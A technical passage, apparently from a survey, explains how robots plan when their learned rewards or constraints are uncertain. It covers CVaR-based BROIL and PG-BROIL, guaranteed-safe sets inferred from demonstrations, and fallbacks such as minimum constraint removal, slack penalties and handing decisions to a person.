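Another difficulty with worst-case planning over rewards is that a reward has no natural zero. Suppose action 1 is worth 10 or 2, depending on which of two samples is true, and action 2 is worth 5 or 6. The worst values are 2 and 5, so the robot chooses action 2. If we instead measure both actions relative to action 1, action 1 is worth 0 in either case and action 2 is worth −5 or 4, so the robot chooses action 1. The worst-case choice changes even though the difference between the actions under each sample and the choice that maximizes expected reward stay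 the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a reference to compare each trajectory with. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the reference is the starting state, and falls back on what it would have done in training if the reference is the average training behaviour. They also tried a reference based on all available trajectories. The average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps usually contained a route similar to one from training.

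The test maps consisted of 5% lava, and the researchers counted how many runs touched it. When the cautious robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it. The cautious robot also did well with 50 raw sensor readings and no lava indicator. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a lava cell as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had a harder inference problem. It had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and work out how uncertain that reward was.

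Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. Later work still uses the planner. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the planner's purpose as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights, and lists the worst case per state or per trajectory as ways to do this. But low variance and a good worst case are different goals. A planner that only minimizes variance chooses a certain reward of 5 over a reward that could be 10 or 20, whereas a worst-case planner does the opposite.

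### The BROIL objective and its linear program

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), replaces the worst case with CVaR and adds the average back in. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q[ψ(π, R)]

R is the uncertain reward function, and ψ measures how well the policy does if a particular reward function is true. Higher ψ is better, so CVaR here is the average of ψ over the share q of the posterior where ψ is lowest. At λ = 1, the robot maximizes its expected performance and ignores risk, while at λ = 0 it considers only this tail. The tail share q is set separately from λ.

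To see what λ does, suppose the delivery robot counts each minute as −1 and each unit of constraint cost as −8, with q = 0.10. Route A has an expected return of about −16.1 and a CVaR of −38.8, compared with −16.4 and −38.0 for route B. The robot takes A if λ is above about 0.71 and B if it is below. Even at λ = 0 it does not wait for the escort, because waiting has a return of −60 under every hypothesis. BROIL has no budget that would rule out route B for its 10% probability of breaking the constraint, which is one reason the method does not carry over unchanged to constraints.

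Let r₁, …, r_N be reward functions sampled from the posterior, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, turned around for returns, gives

CVaR_q = max over σ of { σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ(σ − ψᵢ)₊ }

where ψᵢ is the policy's performance under rᵢ. As in the linear program for costs, an extra variable zᵢ can take the place of each shortfall (σ − ψᵢ)₊. The planner also describes the policy by its discounted visit counts u(s, a), which are the occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ. The return under rᵢ is then Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a). The full problem is:

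maximize λ Σᵢ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ ]

subject to

zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s, and u ≥ 0

The last line ensures that some policy could actually produce the visit counts. It requires the visits to a state to equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states and actions, which the second sum adds up. Every expression is linear in u, σ and z, so a standard solver can find the best policy in polynomial time. The planner then recovers the policy by dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s. (One version of the program in the paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the tail term. With that sign, the objective could grow without limit.)

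Solving the program for a 60-by-60 grid took about two minutes on a laptop. That time excludes sampling the reward functions, which usually requires solving the planning problem repeatedly.

### Absolute return and regret against the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues use two measures of performance. The absolute measure is the policy's return, ψᵢ = return of π under rᵢ. The other, which they call baseline regret, subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward function:

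ψᵢ = return of π under rᵢ − return of the demonstrator under rᵢ

Despite the name, higher values are better. When rewards are based on features, the robot can estimate the demonstrator's return from the feature totals in the demonstrations, without knowing the demonstrator's whole policy. At λ = 1, both measures lead to the same policy, because the demonstrator's average return is a constant. The policies can differ when the objective gives weight to the tail.

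For example, suppose a shortcut crosses two white cells and a red one, while a detour crosses five white cells. Under one hypothesis, the penalty is 3 for a white cell and 4 for a red one. Under the other, the penalties are 1 and 6. The shortcut's total penalty is then 10 or 8, and the detour's is 15 or 5, so the shortcut has the better worst-case absolute return. But if the demonstrator also crossed five white cells, the detour is better on worst-case regret, because its regret score is 0 under both hypotheses, while the shortcut's is +5 or −3.

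The subtraction removes uncertainty that affects the robot and the demonstrator equally. If both cross white cells equally often, the reward for those cells cancels out. The remaining risk comes from doing something the demonstrator did not do or omitting something valuable that the demonstrator did. Regret gives the robot a reference point, much as the training behaviour does in Inverse Reward Design. But a robot that is confident that a state is bad can still lower its risk by visiting it less often than the demonstrator did.

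### Two small tests of BROIL

Brown and colleagues first applied BROIL to a factory that must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. The machine has four states, from new to old, and in each the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of causing very expensive damage, which grows with the machine's age. There were no demonstrations, so the researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from an assumed prior and used the absolute measure with α = 0.99, or q = 0.01.

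At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before it. Intermediate values produced policies in between, and accepting a slightly lower average return greatly improved the tail. Randomizing helps here because the costs of the two actions are uncertain in different ways, and a mixture avoids relying entirely on either action. It does not help the delivery robot meet a hard constraint. The size of the improvement is less certain than it may appear, because the worst 1% contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples.

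The other test was a grid world with red and white cells of unknown cost and an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration suggested that white was better than red and that leaving the grid was good, but it did not show what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set q to 0.05.

With λ = 0, the regret policy avoided red completely, while the absolute policy took a shortcut through part of the red area. Some of the sampled reward functions penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a long detour through white cells risked a low absolute return. As λ rose, the regret policy avoided red less strictly, and at λ = 1 it took the shortcut.

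Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with LPAL and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping the policy as random as possible. LPAL avoided red but was often slow to leave, because it was also designed to match those totals. The maximum entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL performed better than either method, both on average and in the tail.

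This comparison favours BROIL. The researchers did not specify a true reward function and scored every policy on the posterior that BROIL had optimized. They also allowed negative weights in LPAL because they did not want to assume which features were good. By Syed and Schapire's argument, LPAL can then do no better than copy the demonstrator. The test therefore shows that BROIL handles this kind of ambiguity better, but not how it compares with LPAL when the designer knows the signs of the weights. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, since it protects the robot only against uncertainty in the learned posterior.

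### Deriving a policy gradient for BROIL

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them, and a robot arm has neither. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced PG-BROIL, which adapts BROIL's objective to policy-gradient methods. These methods run the current policy and adjust its parameters θ to make the actions that turned out well more likely.

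Let vᵢ be the policy's expected return under reward function rᵢ. The gradient of the average return is simply the average of the gradients, Σᵢ pᵢ∇vᵢ. For the CVaR term, the algorithm first has to find σ. When the policy is fixed, the expression

σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ(σ − vᵢ)₊

consists of straight segments in σ that meet at the values v₁, …, v_N. Its maximum is at one of those points, so the algorithm tries them all and keeps the best, σ*. To estimate each vᵢ, it scores the same recorded trajectories under every reward function. This takes more computation, but the robot does not have to collect more data.

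The algorithm then holds σ* fixed and differentiates with respect to θ. A reward function with vᵢ above σ* contributes nothing, because its shortfall is zero. One with vᵢ below σ* contributes (1/q)pᵢ∇vᵢ. At vᵢ = σ* the expression has a corner and no unique derivative, and Javed and colleagues count such a reward function as part of the tail. Writing 1[vᵢ ≤ σ*] for a number that is 1 in the tail and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the whole objective is

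Σᵢ pᵢ∇vᵢ ( λ + ((1 − λ)/q) · 1[vᵢ ≤ σ*] )

The standard policy-gradient formula expresses each ∇vᵢ in terms of actions the robot has tried:

∇vᵢ = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Aᵢ, the advantage, is the amount by which an action does better than the policy's average behaviour in that state, according to rᵢ. Only the advantage depends on i, so the sum over reward functions can move inside. Each action then has a single weight:

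wₜ = Σᵢ pᵢAᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ( λ + ((1 − λ)/q) · 1[vᵢ ≤ σ*] )

This weight replaces the ordinary advantage in a standard algorithm. At λ = 1, it is the advantage under the average reward function. At λ = 0, it depends only on the tail, the reward functions under which the robot currently does badly. Between these values, all the reward functions count, but those in the tail count more. With λ = 0.8 and q = 0.05, for example, a reward function in the tail has a factor of 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8, six times the 0.8 of one outside it.

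The reward functions in the tail can change after every update. If the robot improves under the worst ones, others may take their place and suddenly gain influence. Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was close to zero, and they think these sudden changes are the likely cause. However, they got similar results with the entropic risk measure, a smoother alternative to CVaR.

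A navigation task illustrated the problem. A simulated robot had to reach a goal near gray regions whose effect on its reward was uncertain. Entering gray was worth +5 on average, but it had a 5% probability of being worth −500 and a 5% probability of being worth −40. Otherwise it was neutral or good. (These values follow the paper's text. Its reward formula subtracts them, which would reverse their meaning.) With q set to 0.04, the tail contained only the −500 case. As λ fell, the robot went from driving straight through the gray regions to almost completely avoiding them.

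But the policy trained with λ = 0, the most cautious setting, had both a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with λ = 0.2. With perfect training, this could not happen, because at λ = 0 the robot maximizes only CVaR. In two other tasks with an assumed prior, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm, lower values of λ led to more cautious behaviour, as intended.

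### Learning from a few preferences

Javed and colleagues also tested PG-BROIL on rewards learned from demonstrations ranked by people or a program. They used Bayesian REX, which turns such rankings into a posterior over reward functions. In the TrashBot task, a robot had to pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. Its only evidence was three pairs of demonstrations, each with one marked as better. The better demonstrations also included more time in the white area, so the goal could have been to collect trash or just to stay in that area.

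In the Reacher task, a robot arm had to reach a target. It learned from five comparisons, none of which contained information about one region of the table. In the test, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

The researchers compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Behavioral cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that uses CVaR to guard against unlucky trajectories. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) finds the most likely reward function, and Bayesian REX maximizes the average reward under the posterior. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 100 test episodes per seed, with 10 training seeds for TrashBot and 3 for Reacher.

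| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in gray | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 28.4 ± 37.7 |
| Behavioral cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 11.3 ± 27.4 |
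| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 5.1 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |

Bayesian REX is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of posterior as PG-BROIL and differs mainly in ignoring the tail. On TrashBot, PG-BROIL collected about five times as much trash as Bayesian REX. The average reward function gave about as much reward for staying on white as for collecting trash, so the Bayesian REX robot gained little by collecting it. But many of the individual reward functions gave white a negative weight, and a robot that merely stayed on white did badly under those. Guarding against the tail therefore made the robot more active in this task.

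RAIL performed poorly. It guards against chance in how the world responds but relies on a single learned reward signal, so it does not guard against uncertainty about what the demonstrator wanted.

On Reacher, the difference between PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX in time at the target is small compared with the spread, and three seeds are too few to establish it. PG-BROIL's advantage is that it entered the uncertain region much less. GAIL and RAIL also stayed out of that region, but they hardly ever reached the target.

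The third task was the Atari game Boxing, in which the score is the number of hits landed minus the number received. After learning from three comparisons, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 over three seeds, while the next best method scored 1.7 ± 5.3. The most likely and the average reward functions both strongly rewarded landing hits, so agents that followed them stayed close to the opponent and took many hits. The agent trained with PG-BROIL tried both to land hits and to avoid being hit.

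Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. They chose it by looking at how the trained robots performed. A user who does not know the true reward could not choose λ this way, so the results show what PG-BROIL can achieve with a well-chosen setting. In a separate TrashBot run in the appendix, the robot collected 9.20 ± 2.19 pieces of trash but spent 2.04 ± 5.94 steps in gray, about twenty times as many as in the main result. The large gain in trash collected therefore appears more dependable than the near-perfect avoidance of gray.

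The choice of q matters too. Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower, that is, when the tail contained at least 20% of the posterior. λ makes a difference with a smaller tail, but that tail may contain very few reward functions. For the experiments with preferences, they kept only 20 reward functions from the posterior, so if these were equally probable, the worst 5% in TrashBot was a single reward function.

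## Satisfying every constraint the demonstrations allow, from 2018

BROIL lets a robot accept a worse tail in exchange for a better average, but a hard constraint doesn't allow that exchange. The methods that Chou and colleagues developed from 2018 began with the rule that a robot may enter a state only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations permits it. This rule requires no probabilities and guarantees safety as long as the true constraint is among those considered, but it often leaves the robot with no way to do its task.

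### How demonstrations label states

The 2018 method divides the space into cells and looks for a value O(z) for each cell z, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It also generates paths that cost less than the demonstration and respect everything the robot already knows, such as its own dynamics and the start and goal. As in the courier example, every cell on the expert's path is safe and each cheaper path contains at least one unsafe cell, so the values must meet two conditions:

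Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper path

The method searches for paths with a lower objective value than the demonstration. It starts from the demonstration, alters it by a random distance in a random direction while keeping the objective value lower, and repeats. A path that differs from the demonstration along its whole length is weak evidence, because any of its new cells could be the unsafe one. The method therefore also alters short stretches of the demonstration, since if only one state has changed, that state must be unsafe.

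Imperfect experts provide less evidence about which paths are unsafe. If an expert's path costs 100 and may be up to 10% worse than the best safe path, only paths that cost less than 100/1.1, or about 91, are certain to be unsafe. When people steered a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it cost less than 90% as much as the demonstration.

To label a cell, the method assumes the cell is safe and uses a solver to look for a set of values that fits the evidence. If there is none, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. The opposite test assumes the cell is unsafe. If no set of values fits, the cell is guaranteed safe. If both assumptions fit the evidence, the cell is labeled "unsure". In the 25-cell grid described earlier, after four demonstrations, 17 cells are labeled "safe", 6 "unsafe" and 2 "unsure".

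The 17 safe cells are exactly those the expert visited. Without an assumption about the constraint's shape, marking one more unvisited cell as unsafe never contradicts the evidence, so no unvisited cell can be guaranteed safe. The paths with lower objective values therefore don't enlarge the area a worst-case planner may use, and on this grid it can only recombine pieces of demonstrated paths.

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) showed that a robot can infer more from demonstrations if it assumes a shape for the unsafe region. The method describes that region with a few parameters, such as the edges of one or more boxes. Suppose the forbidden region is a single stretch of a hallway. A better path that the demonstrator didn't take shows that position 5 is forbidden, and a demonstration passes safely through position 7. Any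 single stretch containing both 5 and 9 would also contain 7, so 9 is safe even though no demonstration went there. The solver can label whole regions in a similar way. It finds the point nearest to a chosen state among those forbidden by at least one constraint consistent with the demonstrations. Every point closer to the chosen state is guaranteed safe.

### The guaranteed-safe set

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, plan new tasks inside the guaranteed-safe set. Let θ be the parameters of one possible constraint, S(θ) the states that are safe if it is true, and F the set of all parameters that fit the demonstrations. The guaranteed-safe set is the intersection

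G = ∩ S(θ) over all θ in F

This means that a state belongs to G only if it is safe under every constraint in F. The expert obeyed the true constraint θ*, so θ* fits the demonstrations and belongs to F. A plan that stays inside G is therefore safe under θ*, however improbable θ* seemed.

The proof fails if F does not contain the true constraint, which can happen when the assumed family of shapes is too simple. Chou and colleagues proved in 2019 that the guarantee holds if the robot allows for more boxes than the true region needs, but not if it allows for fewer. For example, suppose a building has two forbidden rooms and the robot assumes there is only one. Demonstrations that reveal the first room's exact outline would lead the robot to label everything else as safe, including the second room. If no demonstration goes near the second room, the data contain no sign of the mistake.

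A designer can guard against this by allowing a generous number of boxes, but then more constraints fit the data and G gets smaller. In one test by Chou and colleagues, the true region was U-shaped and needed three boxes. Two boxes fitted the early demonstrations but wrongly covered some safe states. Switching to three removed these errors but also reduced the area the robot could classify with certainty.

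F can also exclude the true constraint if the expert is worse than the robot assumes. The 2020 method requires only that each demonstration be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it without breaking a constraint. It tests this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for such an optimum. When a demonstration does not meet them, the method looks for the constraints under which it comes closest to doing so. Chou and colleagues say that the guarantee is then difficult to establish, although the sets still tended to be conservative in their experiments.

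### Why the guaranteed-safe set can become too small

Adding a hypothesis about the expert's motives or the shape of the constraint can remove states from the intersection but never add any. In the delivery example, each hypothesis after H1 removes another route, until only the escort is left. Informative demonstrations eliminate hypotheses, which lets the safe set grow.

When Chou and colleagues tested cases where the robot did not know exactly what the expert was trying to minimize, the number of unknown parameters mattered less than the range of behaviour they could explain. The first family of cost functions had two weights, either of which could be negative. The expert might therefore have wanted the longest possible path, which would explain the detours without any forbidden region, so the method could not guarantee that any area was safe or unsafe. The second family had twenty weights,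 all of which penalized longer movements, and the method recovered the constraint completely.

The guaranteed-safe set G can also split into separate pieces. Suppose a robot has to go down a corridor in which either the left or the right half is closed, but which half is uncertain. Neither half is guaranteed to be safe, so the start and the goal lie in different pieces of G. A worst-case planner finds no path, even though a safe one exists whichever half is closed.

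In their later work on uncertain constraints, Chou and colleagues write that the guaranteed-safe set "can be tiny or disconnected". Their example is a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the demonstrations would have to run up against each of the many constraints before any path for the arm could be guaranteed safe. This led them to plan with a belief over constraints instead.

### Leaving out improbable hypotheses

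A less drastic remedy is to replace F with a credible set and require safety only under the hypotheses in it. For the delivery robot, leaving out H4, which has a posterior probability of 2%, allows route C, as the 95% credible set did earlier. Keeping only H1 and H2, which together have a posterior probability of 90%, also allows route B, but the posterior probability of a violation can then be as high as 10% instead of 2%.

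With so few hypotheses, the robot's behaviour changes in jumps. If it always uses the smallest credible set, it takes C whether the designer asks for 91% or 98%. At 99%, the set includes H4 again, and the delivery takes 60 minutes instead of 25.

When the constraint has many unknown parameters, satisfying every constraint in a credible set may be almost as restrictive as satisfying every constraint the demonstrations allow. Suppose a robot is unsure where the edge of a forbidden box is, and every position within a range of 4 metres is equally likely. A 95% credible set can leave out the most restrictive 20 centimetres. With thirty such edges that vary independently, a 95% set that trims every range equally must keep about 99.8% of each, so it leaves out less than a centimetre per edge. If the set left out the full 20 centimetres for one edge, it could not trim the other twenty-nine at all.

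The planner also has to decide which hypotheses to leave out. Leaving out the least probable ones makes the remaining set as small as possible, but they may not be the ones that obstruct the task. If hypotheses with a combined probability of 5% all concern a part of the building that the robot has no reason to enter, leaving them out would not help it find a route.

### When no plan satisfies every hypothesis

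If the delivery must arrive within 30 minutes, the worst-case problem is infeasible, because the escort takes too long and each of the other routes violates at least one hypothesis. Chou and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated four-rotor drone that had to carry a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. No plan could reach the goal within the allowed 30 time steps while satisfying every possible constraint.

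If H4 is true, the delivery robot has no safe route that meets the deadline, and more information about the building would not create one, whereas in the corridor a safe path exists under either hypothesis and the robot only needs to find out which side is open.

### Proving that no safe plan exists

Before giving anything up, the robot should know whether the task is really impossible or the solver has just failed to find a plan. With four routes, it can check them all. For a linear program, a solver can prove infeasibility by combining the constraints into a contradiction. Let a, b, c and d be the fractions of trips on which the robot takes each route. They add up to 1, and the average time and the cost under H4 must satisfy

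10a + 14b + 25c + 60d ≤ 30

10a + 3b + 20c ≤ 0

Multiplying the second line by 16 and adding it to the first gives

170a + 62b + 345c + 60d ≤ 30

Every coefficient on the left is at least 60 and the fractions add up to 1, so the left side cannot be less than 60. Therefore, no mixture of routes can meet both requirements. The proof uses only the deadline and H4, so it also shows that relaxing H2 or H3 would not help.

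Problems with yes-or-no variables, such as which side of a box to pass, need a longer search. A solver can divide the possibilities into groups and rule out each group in turn. If it finishes without finding a plan, none exists, but if it runs out of time first, there may still be one. Solvers that improve a plan in small steps offer even less certainty, because they may fail from one starting point and succeed from another.

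In Chou and colleagues' method, a state is guaranteed safe if the solver proves that no constraint forbidding it fits the data. If the software treated a timeout as such a proof, the robot might enter a forbidden area, so the software has to label the state "unsure" instead. When the robot is looking for a plan, mistaking a timeout for infeasibility makes it use a fallback it did not need, and some fallbacks deliberately break a constraint.

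Many robots plan by picking random positions and connecting those with a clear path between them. If a path to the goal exists, such a planner will almost certainly find it given enough time. If none exists, the planner may keep searching forever. Li and Dantam therefore run a second search, for a proof that no path exists, while the planner builds its map. The proof is a closed surface with flat faces that lies in forbidden space and separates the start from the goal. Krontiris and Bekris (2017), in *Tradeoffs in the Computation of Minimum Constraint Removal Paths for Manipulation Planning*, caution that proofs of this general kind take a lot of computation, and that practical methods work only for simple shapes or robots with few moving parts.

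A proof that no path exists applies only to the problem the solver received. The quadrotor might have reached its goal safely with more than 30 time steps. If the solver searched only inside the guaranteed-safe set, a path that satisfies the true constraint might still exist outside that set.

### Breaking as few constraints as possible

One fallback is to look for the plan that violates the fewest constraints. Hauser (2013), in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, developed this idea for blocked robots by searching for the smallest set of obstacles that would have to be removed for the robot to reach its goal. With a 30-minute deadline, the delivery robot would take C, because C violates one hypothesis, while B violates two and A violates three.

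If a planner removes H4 from its list of constraint hypotheses, H4 may still be true, in which case the robot will break the constraint. This differs from removing an obstacle, where the path is clear once the robot arm has moved the box.

Counting hypotheses also ignores how probable they are. A planner that minimizes the count would choose a plan that violates one hypothesis with a 70% probability of being true over a plan that violates two with a 1% probability each. Chou and colleagues avoid this by drawing the list of hypotheses at random from the belief. A plan that violates 2 out of 100 sampled constraints then has a violation probability of roughly 2%, so removing the fewest constraints approximately minimizes the probability of a violation.

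Finding the smallest set of violated constraints is difficult because a constraint counts only once, even if two parts of a path both violate it. Krontiris and Bekris illustrate this with two ways of reaching a halfway point, one crossing obstacle 1 and the other crossing obstacles 2 and 3. A greedy planner keeps only the first, since it crosses fewer obstacles. But every path from the halfway point to the goal crosses obstacles 2 and 3, so the greedy planner's full path crosses three obstacles, while the option it discarded would have led to a path crossing only two.

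An exact planner can discard a path only if another path to the same point crosses a subset of the obstacles that the first one crosses, so it may have to keep many paths to each point. The problem is NP-hard, and *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (2023) proves that it remains so even when each obstacle overlaps only a fixed number of others. In tests by Krontiris and Bekris, the greedy planner often found as good an answer as the exact planner but was only slightly faster. They saved more time by considering only paths up to a chosen multiple of the shortest path's length.

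### Slack variables and penalties

Another option is to limit how badly the robot breaks the constraints instead of how many it breaks. The planner adds a slack variable sᵢ to each constraint and charges a price M for using it:

minimize minutes + M Σᵢ sᵢ, subject to C(x, hᵢ) ≤ d + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

As before, C(x, hᵢ) is the plan's constraint cost under hypothesis hᵢ. With a budget d of zero, the slack equals this cost.

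| Route | Minutes | Hypotheses violated | Total slack | Largest slack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 25 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

With the 30-minute deadline, the robot takes A if M is below 0.5 and B if it is above. It never takes C, the route that violates the fewest hypotheses. *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning* (Hauser, 2013) made a similar change for physical obstacles, minimizing how far the robot has to move them instead of how many it has to remove.

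The penalty should apply only after the solver has shown that the strict problem is infeasible, or it should be high enough that the robot never incurs it unnecessarily. Suppose there is no deadline and M is 5. Route B then has a total of 14 + 5 × 6 = 44, compared with 60 for the escort. The robot would take B and risk a violation even though a completely safe option is available. It would wait for the escort only if M were above about 7.7.

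Chou and colleagues suggested in 2019 that slack variables can also help when no constraint fits the demonstrations, perhaps because the expert made mistakes. Their solver then chooses a constraint that agrees with as many of the supposedly unsafe paths as possible. This produces a usable constraint but removes the basis for guaranteeing safety, because the true constraint may disagree with more of those paths.

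### Ordering constraints by importance

A designer can instead rank the requirements and have the robot give up the least important ones first. Krontiris and Bekris mention earlier planners that gave up low-priority tasks in this way. If avoiding forbidden areas ranks above punctuality, the delivery robot waits for the escort and arrives 30 minutes late. If the package contains blood for an emergency operation, the designer might rank the deadline above H4, and the robot would take C.

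A ranking removes the need to set a penalty for violations, but it also rules out accepting a small loss at one level for a large gain at a lower one. A robot that ranks every hypothesized constraint above punctuality would wait a whole day to avoid a 2% chance of a minor violation. The designer also has to rank the requirements before knowing which of them will conflict.

An even weaker rule is to avoid only the states that every consistent constraint forbids. Chou and colleagues offer this as a fallback when the guaranteed-safe set is too small, and call the resulting plans "not definitely unsafe". The rule has no effect on the delivery robot because H1 permits every route, so the robot could take A with its 30% chance of a violation.

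### Backup policies and handing over

The robot can also switch to a backup policy already known to be safe. A natural choice is to return along a demonstrated path, if the robot can travel it in reverse. The robot may then not finish the task, or may finish it late, but it takes no known risk of violating a constraint. Some imitation-learning systems switch to a backup policy when their uncertainty about which action to take is too high, and safety filters can make this switch automatically at run time.

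A backup policy is useful only if the robot can reach it safely. A robot that has entered an uncertain area may have to cross more of it to get out. Before the robot enters, the planner therefore has to check that a safe way back will exist under every hypothesis it is meant to protect against.

Handing the decision to a person is often better than silently relaxing a constraint. The robot can explain which constraints conflict, and Krontiris and Bekris note that a minimum set of constraints to remove gives people a short, understandable explanation. For the delivery robot, the most useful question is whether H4 is true. If it is false, the robot can take C and arrive on time; otherwise, the person must extend the deadline or accept a violation. Asking about H2 or H3 would not resolve the conflict.

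### Why stopping can be unsafe

A robot that stops while a person decides may still break a constraint, because the place where it stops may be forbidden. For example, a delivery robot waiting in front of a fire exit may break a constraint for as long as it stays there. The escort option in the delivery example is safe only because its constraint cost, including during the wait, is zero under all four hypotheses.

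Moving robots also need time and space to stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from an obstacle and has no room to swerve, a collision is inevitable. If a driver needs five seconds to take control, the car will travel 50 metres at its current speed in that time. A quadrotor cannot stop by switching off its motors, and hovering drains its battery.

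Chou and colleagues dealt with this problem in a test with a quadrotor that could detect obstacles only within 2 metres. They added constraints that kept it out of inevitable collision states, from which no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. For example, a quadrotor that can brake at 5 m/s² would have to fly slower than about 4.5 m/s to stop within that range. The team calculated these states with a simplified model of the quadrotor's motion, so the protection depended on how well the model matched the real dynamics.

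## Limiting the probability of violation under a belief, from 2020

The fallbacks above take effect only after strict planning has failed. In their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware constraint learning, Chou and colleagues instead allowed some risk from the start. Their planner minimizes its objective over plans that satisfy the true constraint with probability at least 1 − ε, given the demonstrations. This probability requirement is a chance constraint of the kind Charnes and Cooper proposed, applied to a belief over inferred constraints.

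### From demonstrations to a belief

The method starts by working out which constraints could be true. As before, θ stands for the parameters of one possible constraint, such as the positions of a box's edges. Let c be the expert's cost, and let gᵢ(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 mean that θ permits the i-th state on path ξ. If the expert's path is locally optimal, the KKT conditions require numbers λᵢ such that

∇c(ξ) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(ξ, θ) + (terms for the known constraints) = 0

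with gᵢ(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ(ξ, θ) = 0 for every i

Where the path bends, straightening it would lower the cost, so ∇c is not zero there and another term must cancel it. Under the last condition, λᵢ can be positive only where the path touches the edge of the forbidden region. Unless a known constraint explains the bend, the forbidden region under θ must therefore have an edge there. A θ is ruled out if its region has no such edge or if it forbids a state the expert visited.

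Many values of θ usually remain possible. In one of the paper's examples, a demonstration reveals the left, right and bottom edges of a box-shaped obstacle but not its top. If the top could be anywhere between 1 and 3 metres, the set of possible constraints is infinite. The method describes this set with boxes in parameter space, where each side of a box is a range of values for one parameter. A solver finds the largest box in which every θ meets the KKT conditions, removes it from the search, and repeats until nothing is left.

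Checking infinitely many values of θ is possible because the conditions are linear in θ. If a parameter box has centre θ and half-widths sⱼ, the requirement that a · θ′ ≤ b for every θ′ in the box is equivalent to one inequality:

a · θ + Σⱼ |aⱼ| sⱼ ≤ b

Chou and colleagues prove that if the search ends, the boxes cover every constraint that fits the demonstrations. They also prove that the search always ends when the forbidden region is a union of boxes. Curved constraints may need infinitely many boxes, so for these they use zonotopes, more flexible shapes built from line segments, but zonotopes make the optimization harder.

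To turn the set into a belief, the method assumes that the expert was equally likely to give these demonstrations under any constraint that makes them locally optimal. Bayes' rule then sets the probability of every other constraint to zero and rescales the rest. With a uniform prior, the probability of any group of constraints is its share of the remaining volume.

Under a uniform belief over parameters, some places are still riskier than others. In the example, a point at 1.5 metres has a 75% probability of being forbidden, and a point at 2.5 metres has a 25% probability. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that favours larger obstacles, in proportion to the product of their side lengths, and obtained more cautious paths. If the obstacle's bottom edge is at zero, this prior lowers the probability that a path at 2 metres clears it from 50% to 37.5%. The demonstrations are the same in both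 cases, so they cannot show which prior is right.

### Letting the planner choose which constraints to satisfy

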